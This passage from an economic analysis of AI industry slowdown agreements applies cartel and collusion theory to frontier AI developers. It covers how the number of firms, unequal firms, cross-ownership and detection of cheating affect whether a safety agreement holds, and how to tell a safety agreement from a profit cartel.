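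*The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate by the advisory firm Gartner that the AI industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a pause could let the companies recover their costs, put off stricter laws and block smaller competitors. It could also give them a convenient explanation if their models stopped improving.

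Observers disagree about which companies would gain most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic proposed the slowdown while it was winning the race, making a profit and preparing to go public. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would suit it. But according to a *Barron's* analysis, summarised by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *巴伦周刊：AI放缓中的赢家与输家* (2026), Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX would gain more because they would have time to catch up. In the same analysis, lower training costs would also raise profits at Anthropic and OpenAI, but a price war might follow.

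A safety agreement can aim both to save firms money and to prevent a disaster. The savings make a slowdown look suspicious, but they would also make the agreement easier to keep. In the catastrophe example, with a lone racer creating a risk of 18 percent, the prisoner's dilemma ends at *L* = 72.5 instead of 104 if holding back saves each firm 5.

Whether customers lose from joint restraint in research depends partly on how much firms learn from each other. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. One unit of research lowers a firm's own unit cost by 1 and its rival's by β, the spillover, which lies between 0 and 1. The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is total output, unit costs start at *A*, and an amount of research *x* costs γ*x*²/2. If the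 firms choose their research separately, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose it jointly to maximise their combined profit, but still compete in the market, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²].

Joint research is greater when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, or when β is above one half. With a small spillover, research mostly takes business from the rival, and two firms that decide together do less of it. With a large spillover, research mostly helps the rival, and they do more. Setting *a* − *A* = 10, *b* = 1 and γ = 2 gives these results:

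| Spillover β | Research per firm, separate → joint | Total output, separate → joint | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 → 1.59 | 8.77 → 7.94 | +7% |
| 0.8 | 1.75 → 3.13 | 8.77 → 10.42 | +7% |

Customers get less in the first case and more in the second, but the firms' profits rise equally in both, so an observer could not tell from profits alone which had happened.

In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected their ranking to show that when spillovers are small, full competition comes closer to the socially best level of research than either kind of cooperation. They also expected general research to spill over more than applied development. If so, AI companies that jointly funded and shared general safety research would probably do more of it, while joint limits on product development would probably reduce that development. But in this model research only lowers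 costs, and firms always do less of it than is socially best, so a joint cut can never help the public. That conclusion no longer follows if research can also cause a catastrophe.

Semicollusion occurs when firms collude on one thing, such as price, and compete on another, such as capacity. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009) describes the German coal cartel of the 1920s, which set each member's output as a percentage of its capacity. Members built more capacity to win larger quotas, until the industry could produce about 25 percent more than it had ever sold in a boom. *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* (Fershtman and Gandal, 1994) presents a model in which firms that collude on price but compete on capacity can earn less than if they had not colluded at all. AI companies could repeat this mistake if an agreement gave each a training allowance in proportion to its computing power, because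 each would then have a reason to build more data centres.

Steen and Sørgard note that firms cannot lose by colluding on research if they choose their research first and compete on price afterwards. They also report a 1995 model by Martin in which cooperation on research helps firms collude on prices, because a firm that cuts its price risks losing both agreements. A restraint agreement made for good reasons could therefore help its members raise prices later.

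### Telling a safety agreement from a profit cartel

Higher profits would be a poor test of collusion, since training less saves money whatever the motive. Prices are a better test, because firms that slow down for safety have no safety reason to charge more for the models they already sell. If the cost of running those models kept falling while several members stopped cutting prices, that would suggest collusion but not prove it, because with fewer new models arriving, each firm would face less pressure to cut prices even without colluding. The price war that *Barron's* considers possible would be good evidence against a profit cartel.

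What an agreement limits is also evidence of its purpose. Limits designed for safety should be tightest where the danger is greatest, including on models that a company uses only internally, and should leave harmless products alone. A profit cartel would want to limit whatever its members use to win customers. For example, an agreement that delayed public releases but left internal research unrestricted would spare members some competition but do little about the risks of that research.

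Amodei's case for pacing depends on companies using the time well. If they do, we should see staff and computing power move from capabilities to safety work, and see members share the results. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, independent assessors with access similar to an employee's, could check this. If the savings went mainly into marketing or dividends, the safety explanation would be harder to believe.

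The timing of changes to the limits would also help distinguish a safety agreement from a profit cartel. Members concerned about safety can be expected to tighten the limits after a dangerous incident and relax them when evaluators find that safeguards have improved, even if that hurts profits. A profit cartel would adjust its limits to demand and the cost of capital. In the autumn of 2026 the two motives were hard to separate, because the companies had just had serious security incidents and investors were starting to doubt that AI spending would pay off. An agreement that survived a period of cheap capital and strong demand would be better evidence of concern for safety.

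Two other signs, openness and support for rules that bind everyone, are weaker than they look. The subscribers' complaint, as Stan quotes it, describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Price-fixers usually hide their agreements, but they do so because price-fixing is illegal, and the German coal cartel, which was legal, had no need to. As for binding rules, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports critics' fear that costly certification would entrench the largest AI companies, but companies that sincerely feared a disaster would also want their competitors to follow the rules. A more revealing sign is whether a small firm with a low-risk model has to meet the same costs as a frontier developer.

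The best evidence of whether an agreement serves safety or profit may be how its members react to each other's conduct. Suppose one company secretly trains a dangerous model and never sells it, while another halves the price of an old, harmless one. Members of a safety agreement should respond to the secret model and ignore the price cut, whereas members of a profit cartel would have more reason to punish the price cut.

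## How many firms an agreement can hold

Most of the examples so far had two firms, but more than two companies can build models at or near the frontier. Adding firms changes the critical discount factor because it changes *C*, *D* and *P*. The size of the change depends on how much a firm can gain by cheating alone.

### The threshold for *n* firms

Suppose that *n* price-setting firms, instead of two, split a monopoly profit of *M* equally. As before, a defector takes the whole market once and nobody earns anything afterwards, so *C* = *M*/*n*, *D* = *M* and *P* = 0. The critical discount factor is

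(*M* − *M*/*n*)/*M* = 1 − 1/*n*.

Each new member reduces what a firm earns by complying but not what it can grab by cheating.

Now suppose the firms choose how much to produce, and the price is *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output. Production costs nothing. Together they earn the most by producing *a*/2, which gives each firm *C* = *a*²/(4*n*). If one firm cheats, the others still produce (*n* − 1)*a*/(2*n*) between them. The cheat does best by producing (*n* + 1)*a*/(4*n*), which earns it *D* = *a*²(*n* + 1)²/(16*n*²). Under full competition each firm produces *a*/(*n* + 1) and earns *P* = *a*²/(*n* + 1)². The critical discount factor simplifies to

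(*n* + 1)²/(*n*² + 6*n* + 1).

In the table, *C* is 1, so *D* and *P* are multiples of what a firm earns by complying. With price competition, *D* equals *n* and *P* is 0.

| Firms | Threshold, price competition | Threshold, quantity competition | *D*, quantity competition | *P*, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.64 |
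| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 2.04 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 3.03 | 0.33 |

The threshold rises more slowly when firms compete on quantity than when they compete on price, for two reasons. With nine rivals, a firm that undercuts the agreed price earns ten times its profit from colluding, but a firm that overproduces earns only about three times that profit, because its extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. Punishment also becomes harsher as the group grows. Two firms that return to full competition still earn 89 percent of what they earned by colluding, while ten earn only 33 percent. With price competition, the punishment is already as harsh as it can be with two firms, so adding firms cannot strengthen it.

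At a discount factor of 0.8, an agreement could hold up to five firms that compete on price or thirteen that compete on quantity. But if interest is 3 percent a year and rivals respond within a month, the discount factor is about 0.9975, and the formula for price competition allows up to 400 firms. Either rivals usually take much longer than a month to respond, or large groups fail for reasons that the formula leaves out.

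### Which kind of competition a capability race resembles

A capability race resembles price competition if a small lead wins almost everything, as could happen if the first company to automate AI research permanently pulled away from the rest. It resembles quantity competition if a lead brings only some extra customers, either because the leader has too few chips to serve everyone or because customers can switch to a rival's next model.

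Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a contest between these extremes, in which a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning against any one rival by about 2.5. Among three otherwise equal labs, that lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. Among ten, it raises the chance from 10 to 21 percent, roughly doubling it, whereas a lead in a winner-take-all race would multiply the chance by ten. In a contest like Gan's, the temptation to cheat hardly grows once there are more than a few labs. However, Gan chose 2.5 to make the labs in the model race at an assumed speed, so it does not measure a lead's value in the real market.

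So far the market looks more like quantity competition, because leads have been short and companies that lost them have stayed in business. If AI takes over more of the research that produces new models, a lead could start to compound, and the stricter formula for price competition would fit better.

### What groups do in experiments

In laboratory experiments, collusion declines faster as the number of firms grows than the quantity formula suggests. The formula's threshold rises only from 0.53 with two firms to 0.61 with four. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) reviewed earlier experiments with quantity competition and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under a common design. Pairs colluded to some extent, groups of three tended to produce the quantity that theory predicts without collusion, and groups of four or five never colluded.

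Practice helps pairs of firms collude more than it helps larger groups. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, pairs gradually became collusive, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive. Most participants in such experiments are students, and the effect of group size may be weaker among managers. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites a 2014 study by Waichman and colleagues in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three when participants could not talk, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers.

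AI companies can talk, at least in public. Fonseca and Normann (2012) tested how much talking helps in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*. They had 168 students, each acting as a firm, set prices in groups of two, four, six or eight. Each group served 300 simulated customers who would pay up to 100. The firm with the lowest price got all the customers, and firms that tied shared the profit. Everybody saw every price after each period. The game lasted at least 20 periods, and after that it had a five-in-six chance of continuing each time a period ended. In the main treatments, the groups first played without communicating, then played again with a minute of typed chat before each decision.

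| Firms | Critical discount factor | Average selling price without chat | Average selling price with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

The discount factor was 0.83, if it is taken to be the probability of another period. By the formula, four firms could have sustained a high price without talking, but their prices were far lower. Eight firms should have failed even with chat, but they kept the price above 50 on average. The silent groups had no way to settle on a price and reassure one another, and that mattered more than the incentive constraint. There were only six markets of each size and they varied a lot, so the differences between neighbouring group sizes with chat could be due to chance.

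Talking raised prices most in groups of four, by about 75, compared with 43 for pairs and 54 for groups of eight. The increase was smaller for pairs because they had less need to talk, and for groups of eight because they used the chat less effectively. Other groups of four were allowed to chat at first and then had to continue without it. Their average price in the silent phase was 67, more than ten times that of groups that had never talked. If this carries over to AI companies, a single round of negotiation could continue to have effects after it ends.

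Larger groups also recovered from breakdowns less often. When the price in a two-firm market with chat had fallen below 99, it returned to 99 or 100 in the next period 19 percent of the time. The figure was 12 percent for four firms, 13 percent for six and 5 percent for eight.

Records of real cartels show no such clear effect of numbers. Fonseca and Normann cite several reviews of prosecuted cartels, one of which found that a large proportion were in industries that are not especially concentrated. They suspect a selection effect, since two or three firms may keep prices high without the legal risk of an explicit agreement. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) extends the argument to experiments with quantity competition. If the argument is right, the many large cartels on record show that larger groups need explicit agreements,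 but they are weak evidence of how well those agreements hold.

### More firms, a faster race

The number of firms also affects how dangerous the race is without an agreement. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Being first is very valuable, but AGI may bring doom to everyone. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

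Intuitively, this is because a firm's own safety work protects it only if it wins the race, and each of *n* equal firms has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Moving faster raises a firm's chance of winning by reducing its rivals' chances, and the more rivals it has, the larger their combined chance.

Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, doom is worth −200 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 40 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. Losing the race is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80, so each firm would rather win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a public policy school, that the firms "may as well participate".

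The critical size also affects whether limits on computing power make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend enough of the extra on safety. Above that size, it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on resources could therefore make AGI more dangerous if there are few firms.

In the model, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer approach leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. However, Fudenberg and Koh point out that the firms decide only once. The model can explain why a firm would want to commit, but not whether it would later be tempted to break its word.

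In Gan's model, rivals are less likely to follow a lab that slows down alone when there are many labs. Let Π be the winner's prize and *B* the value each lab keeps whether it wins or not. If one of *N* equally fast labs slows down a little, its rivals slow down as well only if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2). With Π/*B* = 3, a single rival slows down, two rivals do not react, and three rivals speed up.

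In Gan's model, as in the Chicago model, labs race harder as their number grows. Two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. These figures depend on an assumed risk of 75 percent at full speed, so the upward trend is more informative than the exact values. If each additional lab also adds its own risk, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

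The same calibration suggests that an agreement reduces risk more than a merger does. A merger that turns three labs into two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent. If all three labs instead follow the common pace that maximises their joint payoff, the risk falls to 6 percent. Vipra and Korinek also expected concentration to help companies take account of safety risks, but they weighed that benefit against the ordinary harms of monopoly.

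*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can slow a firm down, because the firm may delay entering a market to learn from its rivals' experiments. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on how far two firms will race extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and respond, down to the last one, which also prefers to stop. The argument requires every firm to see immediately when another stops and to trust all the others to reason the same way, which is harder with ten firms than with two.

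### Counting the frontier developers

How many developers an agreement would need depends on what counts as the frontier. The narrowest definition includes only the companies that lead independent rankings, such as those of Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and ranks models. In June 2026, it had Anthropic nearly five points ahead of every other lab, so one could have counted a single leader. On 4 September, it ranked the developers in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.AI and Google, and described the first two as leading. By November, according to Artificial Analysis, Google was releasing new models at a quickening pace. If these have brought Google level with Anthropic and OpenAI, there are three leaders, the same three that Vipra and Korinek put at the front in 2023.

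A second definition includes every developer within six months of the leaders. The September ranking lists seven developers, but that is only a rough estimate of how many meet this definition, because the ranking shows their order and not the time between them. Five of the seven signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. The other two, Moonshot and Z.AI, are Chinese. According to Gan, the accord provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of AI development.

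The broadest definition covers every developer that could cross a given danger threshold while the agreement lasts. Suppose the threshold is *h* months ahead of today's leaders and the agreement lasts *T* months. A developer that is *l* months behind the leaders and keeps up its pace will cross the threshold by the time the agreement ends if *l* + *h* ≤ *T*. If the threshold is six months ahead, a one-year agreement has to cover every developer within six months of the leaders, about seven in all. A two-year agreement has to cover every developer within eighteen months. Nobody has a firm count of those, so the table uses ten as an illustration.

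The last column shows how much trust each agreement would need by giving the chance that all the other members comply if each independently has a 90 percent chance of complying.

| Definition | Developers | Threshold, price competition | Threshold, quantity competition | Chance that all others comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the September ranking | 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 90% |
| The same two and Google | 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 81% |
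| Within six months | about 7 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 53% |
| Able to cross the threshold within two years | 10 or more | 0.90 or more | 0.75 or more | 39% or less |

These figures all treat the developers as equals, although they are not. The last column is still a reason for concern in a stag hunt, where one company that races can ruin the agreement for everyone. Even if each of seven companies seems fairly reliable, the chance that all of them keep their word is only about even.

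An agreement among the two or three leading firms would be the easiest to reach and keep. It could be enough if the main danger comes from the leaders racing each other, because the companies behind them would then be under less pressure to catch up. If any one developer could cause a disaster by itself, the agreement could delay the disaster only until a developer outside it built a sufficiently dangerous system.

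## Unequal firms and the ties between them

An agreement among four firms lasts only if all four prefer to keep it, so its survival depends on the member with the strongest reason to cheat. Identical firms all face the same temptation, but when firms differ, one dissatisfied member can end an agreement that suits the other three.

With price competition, a firm that receives a share *s* of the joint profit *M* has *C* = *sM*, *D* = *M* and *P* = 0, so its critical discount factor is 1 − *s*. For four equal firms, this is 0.75. If the shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the critical discount factors are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the agreement as a whole requires 0.9. The smallest firm sets this threshold because it can multiply its profit by ten for one period by deviating, and it has the least to lose afterwards.

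A different division of the market can solve the problem. At a discount factor of 0.8, every firm needs at least 20 percent. If the second-largest firm gives ten percentage points to the smallest, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, and the agreement can hold.

Ivaldi and colleagues point out that identical firms have no obvious reason to divide a market unequally. Unequal shares usually reflect differences in cost, capacity or quality, and these differences can make the strongest firm the most tempted to cheat on the agreement.

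### Cheaper, larger and better firms

Suppose two firms share a market equally, and customers will pay up to 100 for a product that costs one firm 20 to make and the other 40. Per customer in the market, the high-cost firm earns 30 by colluding, 60 by cheating and nothing in a price war, so its threshold is 0.5. The low-cost firm earns 40 by colluding and 80 by cheating. In a price war it still earns 20, because it can charge just under its rival's cost. Its threshold is (80 − 40)/(80 − 20) = 0.67.

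If the rival's cost were above 60, the low-cost firm would earn more in a price war than from half of a collusive market, so it would refuse equal shares. A quality advantage has the same effect, since a firm whose product is worth 20 more to customers is in the same position as one whose costs are 20 lower.

Differences in capacity also give the larger firm more reason to undercut its rival. For example, in a market of 300 customers, one firm might be able to serve 268 and the other 134. If they divide the customers in proportion to capacity, the large firm serves 200. By undercutting its rival, it could serve 268. In a price war the small firm can take only 134 customers, which leaves the large firm 166 who will still pay the full price. The large firm's threshold is therefore (268 − 200)/(268 − 166) = 0.67. If each firm could serve 201 customers, the threshold would be 0.5 for both.

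*Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) derives a general rule for this case. If the smaller firms together cannot serve the whole market, the lowest possible threshold is the largest firm's share of total capacity, and the firms reach it by setting quotas in proportion to capacity. If the smaller firms can serve the whole market, they can punish the largest firm by eliminating its profit, so its size no longer protects it.

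*Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers* (Vasconcelos, 2005) studies firms that own different amounts of an asset that lowers their costs, and finds that greater inequality hinders collusion. According to *Asymmetric Collusion and Merger Policy* (Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos, 2007), research of this kind identifies two weak points in collusion. Small, inefficient firms gain the least from colluding relative to what they could get by cheating. Large firms lose the most in a price war meant to punish cheating, so they have more reason to break it off.

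An experiment in *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2008) supports the claim that inequality among firms hinders collusion. Sixty participants set prices in markets of 300 simulated customers, each willing to pay up to 100. Total capacity was about the same in every market but was divided differently among the firms.

| Capacities | Critical discount factor | Predicted price without collusion | Average price |
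|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 0.33 | 32.0 | 64.7 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 0.40 | 47.9 | 43.6 |
| 201, 201 | 0.50 | 66.0 | 78.4 |
| 268, 134 | 0.67 | 83.0 | 73.4 |

Only equal firms kept prices above the competitive prediction. The effect was large with three firms and small with two. The formula wrongly implied that three firms would collude more easily than two.

### Payments that keep members in

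The argument that unequal firms make less stable cartels partly assumes that firms punish cheating by returning to ordinary competition. *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) shows that firms can credibly punish a low-cost cheat more severely. In the example above, the high-cost firm could set its price at 20 after a defection. It would sell nothing, because the low-cost firm would match that price and serve every customer. Neither firm would earn a profit, so the low-cost firm's threshold would fall back to 0.5.

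If the firms can also pay each other, cost differences generally make collusion *easier*. For example, the low-cost firm could serve the whole market, earn 80 and pay its rival 34 to stay out. With the severe punishment, both firms would then have a threshold of about 0.43, lower than that of two equal firms. They have more profit to divide because nobody produces at the higher cost.

Such payments need an explicit agreement, and real cartels have made them. Miklós-Thal cites the worldwide cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive, in which firms that sold more than their quota compensated the others by buying from them. This may help explain why prosecuted cartels often have members of very different sizes, as Davies and Olczak found. The cartels they studied had six members on average.

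Some inequality can even help sustain an agreement if one member has to bear the cost of running it. In the model by Ganslandt and colleagues, the most efficient firm bears this cost, and under some ways of sharing the profit, that firm gains enough to cover the cost only if it is moderately larger than its rival. In the European heating-pipe cartel of the 1990s, the engineering company ABB bore most of the costs, including those of a campaign to drive out a competitor, Powerpipe. An AI agreement would also cost money to run, but for more benign purposes, such as developing inspection methods that every member could use.

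### Leaders and followers

Firms in a restraint agreement largely divide their chances of winning. Suppose a leader has a 70 percent chance of winning a prize of 100 and a follower has a 30 percent chance. Racing carries a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe that destroys the prize, while slowing down carries a 2 percent risk. Racing is therefore worth 0.8 × 70 = 56 to the leader and 0.8 × 30 = 24 to the follower.

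If an agreement protected the leader's position so well that the follower's chance fell to 15 percent, the follower would expect only 0.98 × 15 = 14.7. It would refuse, even though the two firms' combined payoff would rise from 80 to 98. The follower would sign if its chance under the agreement were at least 24.5 percent, and the leader would sign if the follower's chance were no higher than about 43 percent. If each firm expected to lose a further 50 in a catastrophe, the range acceptable to both would widen to between 15 and 52 percent.

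The terms of the agreement determine where in that range the firms end up. The leader keeps its lead if every company delays its next model by six months, but the followers can catch up if the companies agree on a ceiling at the leader's current level. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, describes a rule called pacing, under which the leader similarly gives up its lead for the sake of safety. The follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.

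This may explain why Karpf thought a slowdown would favour Anthropic while *Barron's* thought it would favour the companies trying to catch up, and each could be right about a different kind of agreement.

Research on agreements between countries is also divided about whether the leader or the laggard is harder to persuade. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that a leader may pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a leader that refuses to join an agreement because it expects to win. Even a country with an 80 percent chance of winning might do better by joining if it thought the danger was great enough. If it didn't think so, the laggard could offer it concessions.

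Payments could also go from the leader to the follower. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models labs in which the follower receives a share *S* of the prize. If the leader alone pays a cost *I*, and π is the probability that the AI is safe, being first is better than being second only when the prize is worth more than

*I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π].

With *I* = 10 and π = 0.8, this value is 12.5 if the follower gets nothing, 25 if it gets a quarter of the prize and 62.5 if it gets 40 percent. As *S* approaches one half, the prize needed to make winning worth the extra cost grows without limit. AI companies could share the prize by licensing technology to each other, although they would have to agree on what the technology was worth and check that both sides delivered.

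A leader also has more influence over its rivals. Amodei argues that good practices spread more effectively when the leading company adopts them, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, a leader may accept worse terms than a purely commercial firm would, but its rivals cannot easily tell how much worse.

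### How the American developers differ

Of the five American companies in Artificial Analysis's September 2026 ranking, two depend on AI for almost all their income, and the other three belong to firms with large older businesses.

| Company | Place in the ranking | Main income besides AI | Source of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | None of similar size | Largely cloud companies, including Amazon and Google |
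| OpenAI | 2 | None of similar size | Largely partners, including Microsoft and Oracle |
| Meta | 3 | Advertising | Largely its own data centres |
| SpaceXAI | 4 | SpaceX's rocket launches and satellite internet | Largely its own data centres |
| Google | 7 | Advertising and cloud services | Its own data centres and chips |

The ranking of AI firms can change within months. A firm that expects to move up soon has reason to postpone an agreement that would keep it in its current position, while the firm it expects to overtake has reason to sign quickly.

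In the formula, a steady income from another business does not make it easier for a company to slow down. Advertising, for example, brought in about three quarters of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2024, and nearly all of Meta's. If such a company earns an extra 100 per period from advertising whatever happens in AI, then *C*, *D* and *P* all rise by 100, and (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*) stays the same.

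Other income does matter if it makes a company more patient. Suppose a company with a discount factor of 0.9 has a 20 percent chance each period of running out of money. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A company that depends on AI revenue and new investment is more exposed to this risk than Google or Meta, particularly if investors pay for rapid progress. But Google's older income also depends partly on AI. If people replaced web searches with a rival's chatbot, Google would lose advertising as well as AI customers, so its *P* is lower than its AI business alone would suggest.

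One impatient member can be enough to prevent an agreement. Economists call a firm that is unusually reluctant to collude a maverick. Ivaldi and colleagues give an example with three price-setting firms, two patient and one maverick. If the patient firms have a discount factor of 0.8, each needs at least 20 percent of the profit to stay in the agreement, which leaves up to 60 percent for the maverick. The maverick will stay in for that share if its discount factor is at least 0.4. If its discount factor is lower, no division of the profit satisfies all three firms.

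### Different beliefs about the danger

Two companies with the same models, money and chips can still differ in how dangerous they think racing is. In the earlier restraint example, suppose one company takes the danger less seriously and values a race at 9 instead of 6. Its threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.86, so it would cheat at a discount factor of 0.8.

A payment could solve this problem too. If the worried company pays the sceptical one 0.4 per period, the sceptic's threshold falls to 0.8 and the worried company's rises only to 0.64. But beliefs are harder to verify than costs or capacity. A company that is as worried as its rival could pretend to be sceptical to get paid, and a company that makes its fears public weakens its own bargaining position.

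A company that thinks disaster is likely whatever it does could be a less reliable partner than one that thinks disaster is avoidable. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider risks that continue after the firms stop advancing. The firms hold back because of the *additional* risk from going further. If the risk instead rises by the same amount at every level of technology, the race lasts longer, because firms already facing a severe risk have less of a future to protect.

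### Meeting in more than one market

Firms that compete in several markets can punish a defection in one by retaliating in another. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this makes collusion easier. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates their argument with two markets, each with two price-setting firms. In the first, collusion requires δ ≥ 0.5. In the second, each period lasts twice as long, so collusion requires δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.71. If a defection in either market ends collusion in both, any deterrence beyond what the first market needs helps prevent defection in the second, and the firms need only δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.62.

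Competing in two identical markets doesn't make a cartel easier to sustain when firms can see each other's actions. A firm that decides to cheat will cheat in both markets at once, which doubles both its gain and its punishment. Competing in two markets can help if each firm is stronger in a different one, because their advantages then partly cancel out.

There is some evidence from airlines that firms collude more easily when they compete in many of the same markets. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* finds that airlines with little overlap in their routes do not cooperate on fares, while those that meet on many routes coordinate almost perfectly. More contact increases coordination only when the existing overlap is low or moderate.

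AI companies could link two limits in the same way. They release products more often than they start large training runs, so the threat of ending a limit on releases might help enforce a limit on training. But a false alarm about one limit could then end both. In another of Thomas's examples, each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a bad result that looks like cheating. If the agreements are separate, both collapse 1 time in 16. If a bad result in either market ends both agreements, both collapse 7 times in 16.

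Google and Meta also compete in advertising, where either could retaliate against the other. They could not threaten Anthropic in the same way, since it has no comparable advertising business. An AI safety agreement that relied on threats in the advertising market would also be much harder to distinguish from a profit cartel.

### Owning and supplying a rival

A firm that owns part of a rival gains less by cheating, because it bears part of the rival's loss. If two price-setting firms each own a quarter of the other but don't control its decisions, their critical discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.375. If only one firm owns such a stake, its critical discount factor falls to 0.375 but the other firm's stays at 0.5, so the threshold for the agreement is still 0.5.

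Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006), in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*, prove a more general version of this result for any number of identical firms. In their model, a larger stake in a rival never hinders collusion, but it may not help unless every firm holds a stake in at least one other. They acknowledge the result is less clear when firms compete on quantity, because shareholdings then also soften competition after collusion breaks down, which weakens the punishment. An earlier version of the paper, by Spiegel and Gilo, finds that a one-way stake can help collusion if a firm with lower costs owns part of a rival with higher costs.

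The best-known stakes among AI companies are one-way. Court filings in early 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights. Microsoft, which develops its own models, held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Later investment may have changed both figures. Google's stake gives it a reason not to harm Anthropic, but Anthropic has no similar reason to avoid harming Google. According to the model, the stake would strengthen an agreement only if Google were more tempted than Anthropic to break it.

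Supply ties between AI firms can also affect whether an agreement to slow down holds. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) notes that AI developers depend on concentrated cloud and chip markets. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Google therefore earns money when Anthropic trains more, and would lose some of it if both companies slowed down. But Google might also be able to withhold chips to punish Anthropic for breaking an agreement.

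Long supply contracts can also reduce what a customer gains from restraint. Suppose 1 of the 10 that a company gets by holding back in the restraint example is money saved on chips. If a contract obliges it to pay for the chips anyway, *C* falls to 9 and its threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The company would find it easier to keep the agreement if it could postpone deliveries or resell the computing time to someone outside the race.

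## Whether firms can see each other cheat

The thresholds so far are calculated on the assumption that the other firms notice every defection after one period. In Stigler's model, cheating firms are harder to catch because they cut prices in secret, and their rivals have to guess why customers are leaving. An AI company that broke a restraint agreement would be even harder to catch, because it could train a stronger model and use it in its own research for months before any rival lost a customer.

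### How much detection an agreement needs

Now let *q* be the probability that the others detect a defection in the period in which it happens. If they do, they race from the next period on. If they don't, the agreement continues as if nothing had happened. A firm that defects once gains *D* − *C* immediately. With probability *q*, it then loses *C* − *P* in every later period, a loss worth δ(*C* − *P*)/(1 − δ) today. Complying pays at least as well if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which means

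δ*q*(*C* − *P*) ≥ (1 − δ)(*D* − *C*).

The same condition rules out continuing to cheat until the others notice, because the firm faces the same odds each time. When *q* is 1, the condition is the earlier incentive constraint.

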